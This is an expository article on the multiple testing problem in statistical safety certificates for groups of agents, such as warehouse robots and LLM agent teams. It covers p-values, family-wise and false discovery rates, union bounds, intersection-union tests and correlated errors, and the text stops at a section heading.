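# Controlling false positives when certifying the safety of many agents over many timesteps

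## What is tested when a group of agents is certified as safe

A statistical safety certificate is a claim, based on test data, that a system is safe, together with a limit on the probability that the claim is wrong. A single test may be enough for one agent doing one thing, but a group of agents acting over many timesteps often needs a test for each agent at each step. Any of these tests can give a false positive, meaning that it passes something unsafe by chance. Keeping false positives rare across all the tests together, as well as in each one, is an example of the multiple testing problem in statistics.

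For example, four robots might share a warehouse floor for 200 timesteps. Each robot is an *agent*, meaning that at every step it receives an observation (its camera image, its position, perhaps a message from another robot) and produces an action, such as braking or turning left. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, often a trained neural network. A *trajectory* is the full record of one 200-step run, covering every robot at every step. A *safety property* is a condition that someone can check against that record. Here, the property is that no robot comes within half a metre of a person or another robot.

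Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) posed roughly this problem in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. They counted N × T tests for N agents over T timesteps. For the four robots over 200 timesteps, that makes 800 *agent-step tests*, each a statistical test of one safety property for one agent at one timestep. Each test has an error level of 0.05.

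### A single agent-step test

At step 57, robot 3 has some probability p of coming too close to something, because sensor noise and the movements of people make every run a little different. Any p below 0.001 is acceptable in the warehouse. Engineers can't observe p directly, but they can start the robots from the same conditions many times, most likely in simulation, and count the violations.

A hypothesis test begins with a statement that the data may refute, called the *null hypothesis*. In a safety certificate, the null hypothesis is that the system being tested is unsafe, which here means p ≥ 0.001. *StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) takes the same approach to certifying policies from a list of candidates. Each null hypothesis is that a policy's risk exceeds the target, and rejecting it certifies the policy. Certification therefore requires evidence of safety. Fifty runs are too few to reject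 the null hypothesis here, even if they all go well.

Now let them do 2,995 runs without a single violation by robot 3 at step 57. If p were exactly 0.001, the probability of a record that clean would be

0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.04996,

and for any larger p it would be lower. This number is the *p-value*: the highest probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as favourable to safety as the data the engineers saw. The *error level*, written α, is the largest probability of a wrong rejection that they will accept, and they must fix it before they look at the results. At α = 0.05 the p-value falls just under the line, so they reject the null hypothesis and issue the certificate. One run fewer would have given 0.05001 and no certificate. One violation in the 2,995 runs would have given a p-value of about 0.20.

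A p-value measures how well the data fit the tested hypothesis together with every other assumption in the statistical model, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). The calculation assumes the hypothesis is true, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read robot 3's p-value of 0.04996 as a 5% probability that the robot is unsafe. Setting α = 0.05 means that if an unsafe robot went through the whole procedure again and again, it would be certified at most 5% of the time in the long run.

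Inverting this test gives a *one-sided confidence bound*. We test every possible value of p, not just 0.001, and keep those that are not rejected after n clean runs. The largest of these solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n. With α = 0.05 the logarithm is very nearly 3, which gives the "rule of three": after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, because a complication that has not yet occurred can still happen to the next patient. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to a failure probability of one in a billion and finds that certification would take three billion clean runs.

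All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same for every run. For self-driving cars, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings may break such assumptions.

Even when the assumptions about the test runs hold, how much a clean record shows depends on what happens after the agent fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. In one example, the agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the evaluator wants to certify, at 97.5% confidence, that its probability of completing the whole task is at most 1 in 100. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, those forty failures support the claim for at least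 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, they support it for only 10.

The error level limits only the probability of certifying an unsafe robot. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means the probability that a safe robot passes. Navarro and Foxcroft note in their statistics textbook that tests are designed to keep α small, with no matching guarantee for power. If Robot 3's true p is 0.0005, half the permitted limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. At p = 0.0001, the chance is 74%. The engineers could plan in advance for a longer test of about 4,740 runs with one violation allowed, which has the same error level and raises those chances to about 31% and 92%.

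A certifier that never certifies anything produces no false positives, so low power is easy to overlook. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call an evaluator valid if, for every unsafe system, the probability that it ever issues a certificate is at most α. They also require the evaluator to certify a system that never succeeds at any stage of the dangerous task, but it may return "unresolved" every time for other safe systems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a procedure that issued no assurances. Its false assurance rate was therefore zero, which met the requirement of 0.05 or less, but its certification rate in clean conditions was also zero, below the required 0.80.

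### Actions, positions, failure rates and whole runs

People also certify things other than the probability that agents come too close. Mu and colleagues certify an agent's action. They repeatedly add random noise to the agent's observation, see how often it still picks the same action, and derive a *certified radius*. At a stated confidence, the action will not change if the disturbance to the observation is within this radius. A robot planning its route may instead need a certified position for another robot, meaning a distance from the other robot's forecast location within which that robot will be with, say, 95% probability.

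*Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (2025) scores each run by its smallest safety margin over all times and all pairs of agents, then bounds the failure rate, which is the probability that a run's score falls below a set threshold. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) work with agents built on large language models. They require an agent to meet every hard constraint, such as a limit on spending or tool use, at every turn of a run with probability at least p.

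Certifying agents one by one and multiplying the results assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 missions in which one agent hands work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. In that case, adding a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes improves safety much less than multiplying the results would suggest.

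### False certificates and false alarms

In statistics, rejecting a null hypothesis is a "positive" result, whatever the hypothesis is. For a certificate, the null hypothesis is "this is unsafe", so a false positive is a *false certificate*, meaning that a robot is put to work with a violation probability above the limit. A monitor, which watches the robots while they work, has the opposite null hypothesis, "this is safe", and rejecting it sets off an alarm. Its false positive is a *false alarm*, which makes someone stop work on the floor to inspect a robot that was operating safely.

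*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes monitoring software that compares each new reading with readings from normal operation. The p-value is, apart from a small correction, the share of normal readings that were at least as extreme as the new one. False alarms take time to investigate, and people stop trusting a system that raises too many. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that lowering the error level to reduce false alarms also makes the software miss more real anomalies.

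Lowering α therefore makes certification safer but monitoring less safe. When the engineers lower α from 0.05 to 0.01 in the test of robot 3, the number of clean runs required rises from 2,995 to 4,603. Fewer unsafe robots pass, but more safe ones fail. Suppose a monitor's reading follows a bell curve in normal operation and a hazard raises it by three standard deviations. The monitor misses about 9% of hazards at α = 0.05 and about 54% at α = 0.001. These misses are false negatives, the dangerous error for a monitor, and α sets no upper limit on them.

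Not every test done before deployment has "unsafe" as its null hypothesis. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests of AI systems around the hypothesis that the system is good, with a failure probability about half the permitted maximum. A type 1 error (the usual statistical name for a false positive) then means rejecting a good system. Accepting a bad one is a type 2 error, which has a separate limit, β. A requirement there that type 1 error be at most 0.05 therefore does not limit false certificates.

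### Counting errors over 800 tests

One test can produce at most one false positive, but 800 tests can produce many, so "the error rate" needs a definition. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) sorts the test outcomes into a table that statisticians still use. The table below does this for the robots, using invented counts in which 40 of the 800 agent-steps are actually unsafe and the tests certify 700.

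| | Not certified | Certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (null hypothesis true) | U = 38 | V = 2 | 40 |
| Safe (null hypothesis false) | T = 62 | S = 698 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | R = 700 | 800 |

V is the number of false certificates and R is the total number of certificates. The engineers see only the bottom row. They know that they issued 700 certificates but not that two are false, so any guarantee has to concern what the procedure does on average or with high probability. On average, two false certificates are expected here, because each of the 40 unsafe agent-steps has a 5% chance of passing.

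The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The *false discovery rate* (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed as an alternative, is the expected share of false positives among the rejections:

FDR = E[V/R], with V/R counted as 0 when R = 0.

The FWER and the FDR can differ greatly. A procedure that produced the counts in the table every time would have an FWER of 1, since there is always a false certificate, and an FDR of 2/700, or about 0.003. The FDR never exceeds the FWER, because V/R is at most 1 when there is a false positive and 0 when there is none. Any procedure that holds the FWER to 0.05 therefore also holds the FDR to 0.05, but controlling the FDR does not necessarily control the FWER. The two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, which for the robots would mean that all 800 agent-steps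 are unsafe. Every certificate would then be false, so V/R would be 1 whenever any certificate was issued.

Xu and Lu control the FWER, so that with probability at least 1 − δ their list of certified policies contains no unsafe one. (They write δ for the error level and α for the amount of risk they tolerate, but notation varies between papers on certification.) An operator can then pick any policy from the list, for any reason, without testing it again. Hennhöfer and colleagues control the FDR, which for a monitor is roughly the share of investigation effort spent on false alarms. In a demonstration on the Statlog Shuttle data set with a target of 0.2, their monitor caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. Because the FDR is an average over repetitions, the share of false alarms in any one run can exceed the target.

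## Counting the tests and how fast errors accumulate

The warehouse's 800 agent-step tests cover only one property. A second property for each robot, such as a speed limit, would double the count to 1,600. For N agents, T steps and K properties, the number of tests is

m = N × T × K.

When agents take turns, the number of tests equals the number of timesteps, T. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor for teams of language-model agents. After every turn, the auditor decides whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm. Only one agent acts per turn, so a 50-turn run needs 50 verdicts whether the team has three members or ten.

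Some properties belong to pairs of agents. With four robots and 200 steps, the engineers could test whether each robot has anything within half a metre of it, which takes 800 tests. Or they could test whether each pair of robots is too close, which also tells them which robots to fix. Each of the N robots has N − 1 possible partners, but N(N − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Four robots make 6 pairs per step, which takes 1,200 tests over 200 steps. A hundred robots make 4,950 pairs per step, which takes 990,000 tests, compared with 20,000 if the engineers test robot by robot.

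Robot planners do check separation in pairs. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) compares each candidate path of one robot with the predicted paths of every teammate, and counts a collision if the two come too close at any timestep. *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2018) has a formula for how the risk grows with the number of pairs. Suppose one robot's manoeuvres keep it clear of another with probability θ. If both robots take evasive action, the pair collides with probability at most (1 − θ)², and the bound on any collision among N robots is

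1 − (2θ − θ²)^(N(N−1)/2),

with one factor for each pair. At θ = 0.99, this comes to 0.06% for four robots and 39% for a hundred. These are probabilities of real collisions, not of wrong test results, but wrong results build up over pairs in the same way.

### Tests that are easy to forget

The count so far covers one warehouse layout. If the engineers test five layouts and issue certificates for each, they have 4,000 tests. If too few robots pass at half a metre and they try again at 40 centimetres, they have 8,000, and the first 4,000 still count even if nobody reports them.

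Repeating a failed test also adds to the count. Suppose robot 3 has a violation in its first 2,995 runs at step 57, and the engineers blame bad luck and run a new set. A robot exactly at the permitted limit now has two chances to pass and a nearly 10% probability of being certified. Checking results as they come in, with the option of stopping when they look good, also adds tests.

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists dose groups, time points and patient subgroups as sources of extra tests, even when a trial measures only one outcome. They matter whenever a good result on any one would be enough to claim that the drug works. The FDA wants companies to specify all their endpoints, time points, patient groups, doses and analyses in advance, because adding an analysis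 later can raise the risk of a false positive again.

### From one test to 800

Take m independent tests whose null hypotheses are all true, each with a probability α of a false positive. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. All m avoid it with probability (1 − α)^m, so the family-wise error rate is

FWER = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

The FDA calculates that when a drug trial tests each endpoint at a significance level of 0.025, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% with two independent endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten.

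Tests are often not independent, and then the formula can be wrong in either direction. The *union bound* is an upper limit that holds for any kind of dependence. Let V be the number of false positives, as in the table of 800 robot tests. Whenever there is a false positive, V is at least 1, so the average of V can't be smaller than the probability that V ≥ 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are related, so the average of V is the sum of the m individual false positive probabilities. Each of these is at most α. Therefore

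FWER = P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V] ≤ mα,

and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is min(mα, 1). Mu and colleagues state it in this form for the N agents at a single step. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) applies the same argument over time, to a tracker that draws a region around its estimate of an object's state at each step. The probability that the true state is ever outside its region is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single steps.

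At α = 0.05, with every null hypothesis true, the numbers are as follows.

| Tests | Example | Chance of any false positive, if independent | Union bound | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One robot, one step | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | Four robots, one step | 18.5% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 10 | Four robots and their six pairs, one step | 40% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 20 | Four robots, five steps | 64% | 100% | 1 |
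| 100 | Four robots, 25 steps | 99.4% | 100% | 5 |
| 800 | Four robots, 200 steps | Over 99.99% | 100% | 40 |
| 1,200 | Six pairs, 200 steps | Over 99.99% | 100% | 60 |

With independent tests, a false positive is more likely than not by the fourth step. The chance of no false positives across all 800 tests is about 1.5 in a billion billion. The union bound reaches 100% at 20 tests and is uninformative beyond that, but it is close to the probability for independent tests when mα is small. If each of the 800 tests had an error level of 0.0001, the bound would be 8% and the probability for independent tests would be 7.7%.

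The table gives the worst case for certification, because only tests of unsafe agent-steps can produce false certificates. If 40 agent-steps are unsafe, as in the earlier example, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 87%. Even this figure assumes that all 40 are exactly at the permitted limit. An agent-step with twice the permitted violation probability would produce 2,995 clean runs only about 0.25% of the time.

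A monitor comes close to the worst case for false alarms when everything is safe, because its null hypothesis is "this is safe". On a safe floor, a monitor that tests every robot at every step with α = 0.05 raises an average of 40 false alarms per run, or one every five steps. The auditor built by Zhang and colleagues halts the run when it raises an alarm, so a safe run finishes only if the auditor raises no false alarms. If it had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, it would halt about 39% of safe 50-turn runs.

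### When errors come together

The 800 tests in the warehouse would not be independent. Fresh runs for every agent-step would total about 2.4 million, so the engineers would almost certainly use the same 2,995 runs for all the tests. If people happen to get in the way less than usual in those runs, many robots will look safer than they are at many steps. Robots that share a floor also react to each other, and one that is too close to something at step 57 is probably still too close at step 58. Monitors have a similar problem. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that their software computes all its p-values from the same set of normal readings, so any oddity in that set affects every p-value.

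At one extreme, all 800 tests are right or wrong together, so they amount to a single test and the FWER stays at 5%. The expected number of false certificates is still 40, because it doesn't depend on whether the tests are independent, but there are none 95% of the time and 800 the other 5%. At the opposite extreme, errors never coincide. With 20 tests at 0.05, exactly one can be wrong every time, which gives an FWER of 100% and makes the union bound exact. Tests that share data or surroundings usually lie between perfect dependence and independence.

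Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured the dependence between errors in a two-stage system for detecting network intrusions. The first stage classifies the traffic and the second identifies the type of attack. Each stage returns a set of possible labels and makes an error if the true label is not in the set. Across six language models and two data sets, the correlation between the two stages' errors ranged from about 0 to 0.78, depending on the task. Li also paired stages run by different models, and shuffled the pairs so that the two stages no longer had the same input. The remaining correlation came from the inputs, since traffic that is hard to classify is often hard to match to an attack type too, and was not explained by using the same model at both stages.

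A correlation like this lowers the chance of at least one error, because some of the errors fall on the same inputs. But it raises the chance that a backup system fails, because such a system fails only when all its parts fail together. The copied agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested had this problem.

Li proves that, in general, the correlations between pairs of tests aren't enough to compute the FWER when there are three or more stages. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and counts each head as an error. If a third error occurs when the coins differ, any two of the three errors are independent, and the chance of at least one is 75%. If the third error instead occurs when the coins match, any two are still independent, but the chance of at least one is 100%.

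Li gives one condition weaker than independence under which the growth formula is an upper limit. At each step, the probability of an error, given no error so far, must be at most α. The chance of getting through T steps without an error is then at least (1 − α)^T, however else the steps depend on each other. An error level that holds only on average over all runs doesn't guarantee this bound.

Dependence over time also makes the count a little arbitrary. If the engineers record the robots twice as often, they have 1,600 tests of the same movements. The same problem arises in planning robot paths. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) compared the true collision probability of a path with two common approximations that check the path at a series of points. One adds the collision probabilities at those points. The other multiplies the probabilities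 of avoiding a collision and subtracts the product from 1. As the number of points grew, the first estimate passed 1 and kept rising, while the second levelled off at 1. Both approximations ignore the high correlation between neighbouring points near an obstacle.

*On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) concludes that, if collisions at different points are treated as independent, dividing any path finely enough makes a collision almost certain. One remedy in that paper is to count, at each point, only collisions in the area the robot has newly entered. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) warns that overestimating the risk can leave the planner with no acceptable path, so the robot may freeze.

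### A model for shared errors

The *beta-binomial model* is a simple way to quantify partial dependence. Suppose 32 observers watch the same scene and each may raise a false alarm. A confusing scene may fool many of them. The model gives each scene its own false alarm rate p, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. Once p is fixed, the observers' errors are independent. Across all scenes, the mean false alarm rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two observers' errors is 1/(a + b + 1).

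For a given p, the chance that N observers raise no false alarm is (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives

P(no false alarm) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

With a = 0.35 and b = 4.65, the mean false-alarm rate is 7% and the correlation is about 0.17. The first factor is 0.93. The second is about 0.942, because a scene that didn't fool the first observer is probably one of the easier ones. The third is 0.95, and the factors keep rising. Multiplying the first 32 gives about a 48% chance of no false alarm, compared with 0.93³², or about 10%, if the observers were independent.

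For the 800 agent-step tests, with a mean error rate of 5% and the same correlation (a = 0.25, b = 4.75), the model gives an FWER of about 73% when all the null hypotheses are true. That is well below the near certainty of a false positive with independent tests, but still far above 5%. The figure is only a rough guide for robots, because the model gives every pair of tests the same correlation, whereas tests at steps 57 and 58 are surely more correlated than tests at steps 57 and 190.

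### False alarms in teams of cameras

*Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how false alarms build up in teams of up to 32 agents. The agents were copies of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Each agent saw one camera's view of a computer-generated room and had to say whether it contained, for example, an apple. The team's answer was yes if any agent said yes. The main experiment used 260 rooms and eight kinds of object.

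A single agent answered yes for 91.7% of the kinds of object its camera could see and for only 7.0% of those absent from the room. But the team's accuracy on absent objects fell from 79.9% with four cameras to 46.6% with 32.

Chang and colleagues then tried to use small teams to predict this fall in accuracy. They fitted the beta-binomial model to the answers of four cameras in one set of rooms and forecast the accuracy of larger teams in other rooms. They also made a forecast that treated the cameras as independent, for comparison. The table shows accuracy on absent objects.

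| Cameras | Observed | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.9% | 80.2% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 69.1% | 69.0% | 64.4% |
| 16 | 60.6% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| 32 | 46.6% | 44.1% | 34.0% |

The independent forecast for 32 cameras is well above the 10% of the worked example because each kind of object had its own false alarm rate, and some kinds were rarely mistaken. Over 15 settings, which included scans of real rooms and images from a car with seven cameras, the beta-binomial forecast was off by 2.6 points on average and the independent one by 11.0. The beta-binomial forecast was too pessimistic in 14 of the 15, by up to 6.7 points. On the real scans, the added frames lay between the four used for the fit and may have overlapped more, which would make their errors more correlated than the fit assumed. Engineers who estimate dependence from widely spaced timesteps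 and then test every step could underestimate the correlation in the same way.

The null hypothesis in this study is that the object is absent, so a false positive is a false alarm, a report of something that isn't there, rather than a false certificate. Suppose the object were a person and the team declared the floor clear only when no camera reported one. A false certificate would then require every camera to miss the person, so trusting any camera's yes makes false certificates rarer as cameras are added. The team found about 98% of the visible objects with four cameras and practically all of them with 32.

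False alarms fell by about 40% when the agents were told to say yes only if they could clearly see the object, but false alarms still built up as the team grew. Raising the threshold with the size of the team worked better. In the simplest version, an agent says yes only if its estimated probability that the object is present is above a cutoff, and the best cutoff rose from 0.97 for four cameras to 0.9999 for 32. This method raised the 32-camera team's average accuracy over present and absent objects from 73.3% to 94.8%. Using a four-camera cutoff with 32 cameras lowered accuracy by 10.2 points.

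In another version, the team combines the agents' probabilities into one score. With the threshold for four cameras, a team of 32 would raise a false alarm for 39.7% of absent objects. With a threshold fitted for 32, it did so for 1.1%. But at 16 cameras, this version found only 72.5% of the objects that a single camera could see, compared with 87.0% for the simpler cutoff.

Chang and colleagues fitted these thresholds on labelled rooms, where they knew the right answers, and twenty such rooms worked nearly as well as the full set. For the larger teams, they also tried computing the threshold from the four-camera beta-binomial model instead of using labelled rooms. This worked on the real scans, where the result was within 1.2 points of the fitted threshold's. In the computer-generated rooms, the computed threshold was too strict for large teams and lost 7.0 points with 32 cameras, and 13.6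 with a smaller model. Very high cutoffs depend on rare, extreme errors, and four cameras provide little evidence about those.

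## Deciding what the certificate claims and which error to control

False positives build up over the warehouse's 800 agent-step tests, but how much that matters depends on what the engineers write on the certificate. They could use the same kind of test to support four different claims:

- "All four robots are safe at every step." This is a *conjunctive claim*, a single claim that is false if even one of the 800 agent-steps is unsafe. The error to control is the probability of issuing the certificate in that case.
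- "These robots are safe", followed by the names of the robots that passed. Someone may rely on any name on the list, so even one false certificate matters and the engineers need to control the FWER.
- "Most of the robots on this list are safe." A few false certificates are tolerable here, so the engineers can control the FDR, the expected share of false ones.
- "An alarm means trouble." This claim is about a monitor, and the error to control is the probability of at least one false alarm during a safe run.

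"Safe" here still means a violation probability below 0.001 at a given step. Even if that is true of all 800 agent-steps, the union bound only guarantees that the probability of a violation somewhere in a run is below 800 × 0.001, or 80%. Engineers who want to certify whole runs have to test the probability of a violation per run directly.

### Why a joint claim needs no correction

The conjunctive claim needs no correction, even though it covers the most. If the engineers issue the certificate only when all 800 tests pass, each test can keep its error level of 0.05, and the probability of a false certificate is still at most 0.05.

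To see why, suppose the claim is false. Then at least one agent-step is unsafe, say robot 3 at step 57. The engineers don't know which one it is, but it is the same one however the test runs turn out. They issue the certificate only if every test passes, including the test of robot 3 at step 57, and that test passes an unsafe robot with probability at most α. Therefore

P(all 800 tests pass) ≤ P(robot 3 passes at step 57) ≤ α.

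The other 799 tests can only make a false certificate less likely. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because the engineers use the same runs for all of them.

When the engineers certify agent-steps one by one, every unsafe agent-step is another chance to issue a false certificate. The joint rule issues a false certificate only if all the unsafe agent-steps pass, so each one is another chance to prevent it. In the earlier example, 40 of the 800 agent-steps were exactly at the permitted limit. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 passes is 87%, and the chance that all 40 pass is about 1 in 10⁵².

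Berger proved the general result in a 1980 technical report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, and *Technometrics* published the paper in 1982. His example was upholstery fabric that must meet all nine requirements of an American standard, including breaking strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Under Berger's rule, the buyer tests each property at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The buyer doesn't need to model how the nine measurements depend on each other, which would be very hard. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The null hypothesis is a union ("this property is bad, or that one is, or…"), and the test rejects it only when all the separate tests reject.

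Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the error can come as close to α as you like. The worst case is a product that barely fails one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the warehouse, this would happen if robot 3 had a violation probability of exactly 0.001 at step 57 and nothing else ever went wrong. The engineers would issue a false certificate with probability 0.04996, the same as for a single test.

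The engineers can also add requirements that involve no statistics, such as a working emergency stop on every robot. Failing any of these requirements rules out a certificate, so adding them never increases the chance of a false certificate. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) includes such requirements in its version of the proof.

The same rule helps when it is unclear which test to trust. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) considers medical researchers who estimate a treatment's effect in several ways, each with its own assumptions. If they report an effect only when every analysis finds one, their false positive rate is at most α as long as at least one analysis is valid. Engineers with two simulators, of which perhaps only one is accurate, could likewise require the robots to pass in both. Dividing α between the simulators would not correct for an inaccurate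 one.

### The same proof for confidence bounds

The engineers may want to report how safe the robots are as well as whether they passed. Let pₖ be the violation probability at agent-step k, and let Δₖ = 0.001 − pₖ be the true safety margin, which is positive if the agent-step is safe. Let Lₖ be a 95% lower confidence bound on that margin, so that Lₖ ≤ Δₖ with probability at least 0.95. The engineers issue the joint certificate if the smallest of the 800 bounds is above zero.

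If agent-step k is unsafe, then Δₖ ≤ 0. The smallest bound can be above zero only if Lₖ is, and in that case Lₖ is higher than the true margin. With α = 0.05, this gives

P(min L > 0) ≤ P(Lₖ > Δₖ) ≤ α.

The smallest bound is also a valid 95% lower bound on the worst margin in the warehouse. Let k now be the agent-step with the smallest true margin. The smallest bound is at most Lₖ, and Lₖ is at most Δₖ with probability at least 0.95. The engineers can therefore print the smallest bound on the certificate without a correction.

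*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares two AI systems when nobody knows exactly what mix of tasks they will face. For each of several possible mixes, the evaluators compute a lower bound on the first system's advantage. They declare it better on every mix once the smallest bound is above zero. The bounds are *anytime-valid*, meaning that the error guarantee holds however often the evaluators look at the data and whenever they stop. The probability of ever making a false declaration is at most α, whatever the number of mixes. If the evaluators also want to be able to declare the first system worse on every mix, they have to run each of the two tests at α/2, because there are then two ways to be wrong.

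The engineers can't use the result to publish 800 separate margins and say with 95% confidence that all of them are correct. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so up to 40 could be wrong on average. The usual remedy, described in *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026), is to compute each of m intervals at an error level of α/m, which makes every interval wider.

### What the engineers must fix in advance

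The proof works because the unsafe agent-step has to pass its own test, which is no longer true if the engineers can remove a test after seeing its result. If they blame each failure on a camera fault and take that agent-step off the certificate, the remaining tests always pass. In the example with 40 unsafe agent-steps, an average of two would stay on the certificate. The same problem arises if the engineers look at the data before choosing which steps to test.

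Drug regulators make the same exception to multiple testing corrections, for the same reason. Some trials have several *co-primary endpoints*, outcomes that must all improve before a company can claim that its drug works. For migraine, these could be headache pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The FDA requires no correction in such trials because there is only one way to succeed. EMEA, the European medicines agency, had taken this position twenty years earlier in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), where it wrote that companies in this situation have "no intention or opportunity to select the most favourable result". The FDA does want a correction if either of two outcomes would be enough, as with a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring.

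If only 799 of the 800 tests pass, there is no certificate, and the engineers also can't declare just those 799 agent-steps safe. That would be a new set of claims, with a much higher chance that at least one is false. If all 800 tests pass, they may say, for example, that robot 3 is safe at step 57, because this follows from the joint claim.

### The price in power

A rule that requires every test to pass often rejects safe systems. In an example from the FDA, a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent co-primary endpoints has only a 64% chance of success on both, so the FDA suggests planning for about 90% on each. It advises companies to think carefully before using more than two. EMEA points out that without independence, the probabilities of failure can at worst add up. Two tests that each have a 20% chance of failing a good drug could then fail it 40% of the time.

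The warehouse has 800 tests. If every agent-step is safe and each test passes with probability 0.95, independently, the chance that all 800 pass is

0.95⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

On average, 40 tests would fail even though nothing is wrong. For an 80% chance of a joint certificate, each test would have to pass with probability 0.99972. If a test requires 2,995 clean runs, the violation probability at each agent-step would have to be about 1 in 10.7 million, more than 10,000 times lower than the permitted limit.

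A longer test that allows a few violations makes a safe system much more likely to pass. Suppose the true violation probability is 0.0001 at every agent-step, a tenth of the limit. With about 11,840 runs and up to six violations allowed at each agent-step, each test still has an error level of 0.05, but a safe agent-step fails about once in 4,300 tests. The chance that all 800 pass is then at least 81%, however the tests depend on each other. All the tests can share the same runs, so a usable joint certificate needs about four times as many runs as before.

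Another proposal is to raise the error level of the separate tests, which could make up for the low power (Rubin, 2026, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*). The FDA has considered levels of 0.06 or 0.07 for co-primary endpoints and finds them unacceptable because they could weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease. Berger's worst case is another reason not to raise the level. If only one agent-step is unsafe, the joint certificate has no more protection than that one test provides, so at a level of 0.07 the probability of a false certificate could be 7%.

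Combining the test results more cleverly would also gain little. Berger showed that, under stricter assumptions, his rule has the highest power of any non-random rule under which better results never turn a pass into a fail.

### A list that people can rely on

If robot 3 fails, the warehouse operators may still want to use the other three, so they need a list of safe robots. Listing robot 1 means claiming that it is safe at all 200 steps. If the engineers list it only when it passes all 200 tests, the chance of wrongly listing it is no higher than the error level of one test. They therefore need to correct for four robots instead of 800 agent-steps. By the union bound, an error level of 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for each test keeps the chance of wrongly listing any robot to at most 0.05, and this takes about 4,380 clean runs. If the list had a separate entry for each agent-step, the level would be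 0.05/800 and the engineers would need about 9,680 runs.

With the FWER at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the list contains no unsafe robot. Hemerik warns that this 95% does not carry over to lists known to name at least one robot. If all four robots are unsafe, the list will probably be empty, but any robot it does name is a mistake. The guarantee also has to be *strong* control, meaning that it holds whichever robots are unsafe. *Weak* control covers only the case in which every robot is unsafe, so it is little use for a mixed fleet.

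Rubin disagrees that separate claims need a correction. He divides statistical claims into three kinds: a claim about one hypothesis, a claim that at least one of several effects exists, and a claim that all of them do. Only the second kind needs a correction, because any one of the tests can establish it. In Rubin's view, the error rate applies to the reported claim, so a certificate for robot 3 has a 5% error rate no matter how many other robots the engineers tested. He contrasts this with the "error statistical" approach of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which unreported tests also affect the error rate.

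Rubin's argument is sound for a robot the buyer named beforehand, since testing other robots doesn't make that robot any more likely to pass. It is much weaker for a buyer who sees only the robots that passed. If a supplier tests 20 robots, all exactly at the permitted limit, on average one will pass, and every robot the supplier shows will be unsafe. Rubin accepts that hiding failed tests can bias wider conclusions. Controlling the FWER also matters in the warehouse because the robots share a floor and one unsafe robot is enough to hurt someone.

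### Why the false discovery rate can't support a joint claim

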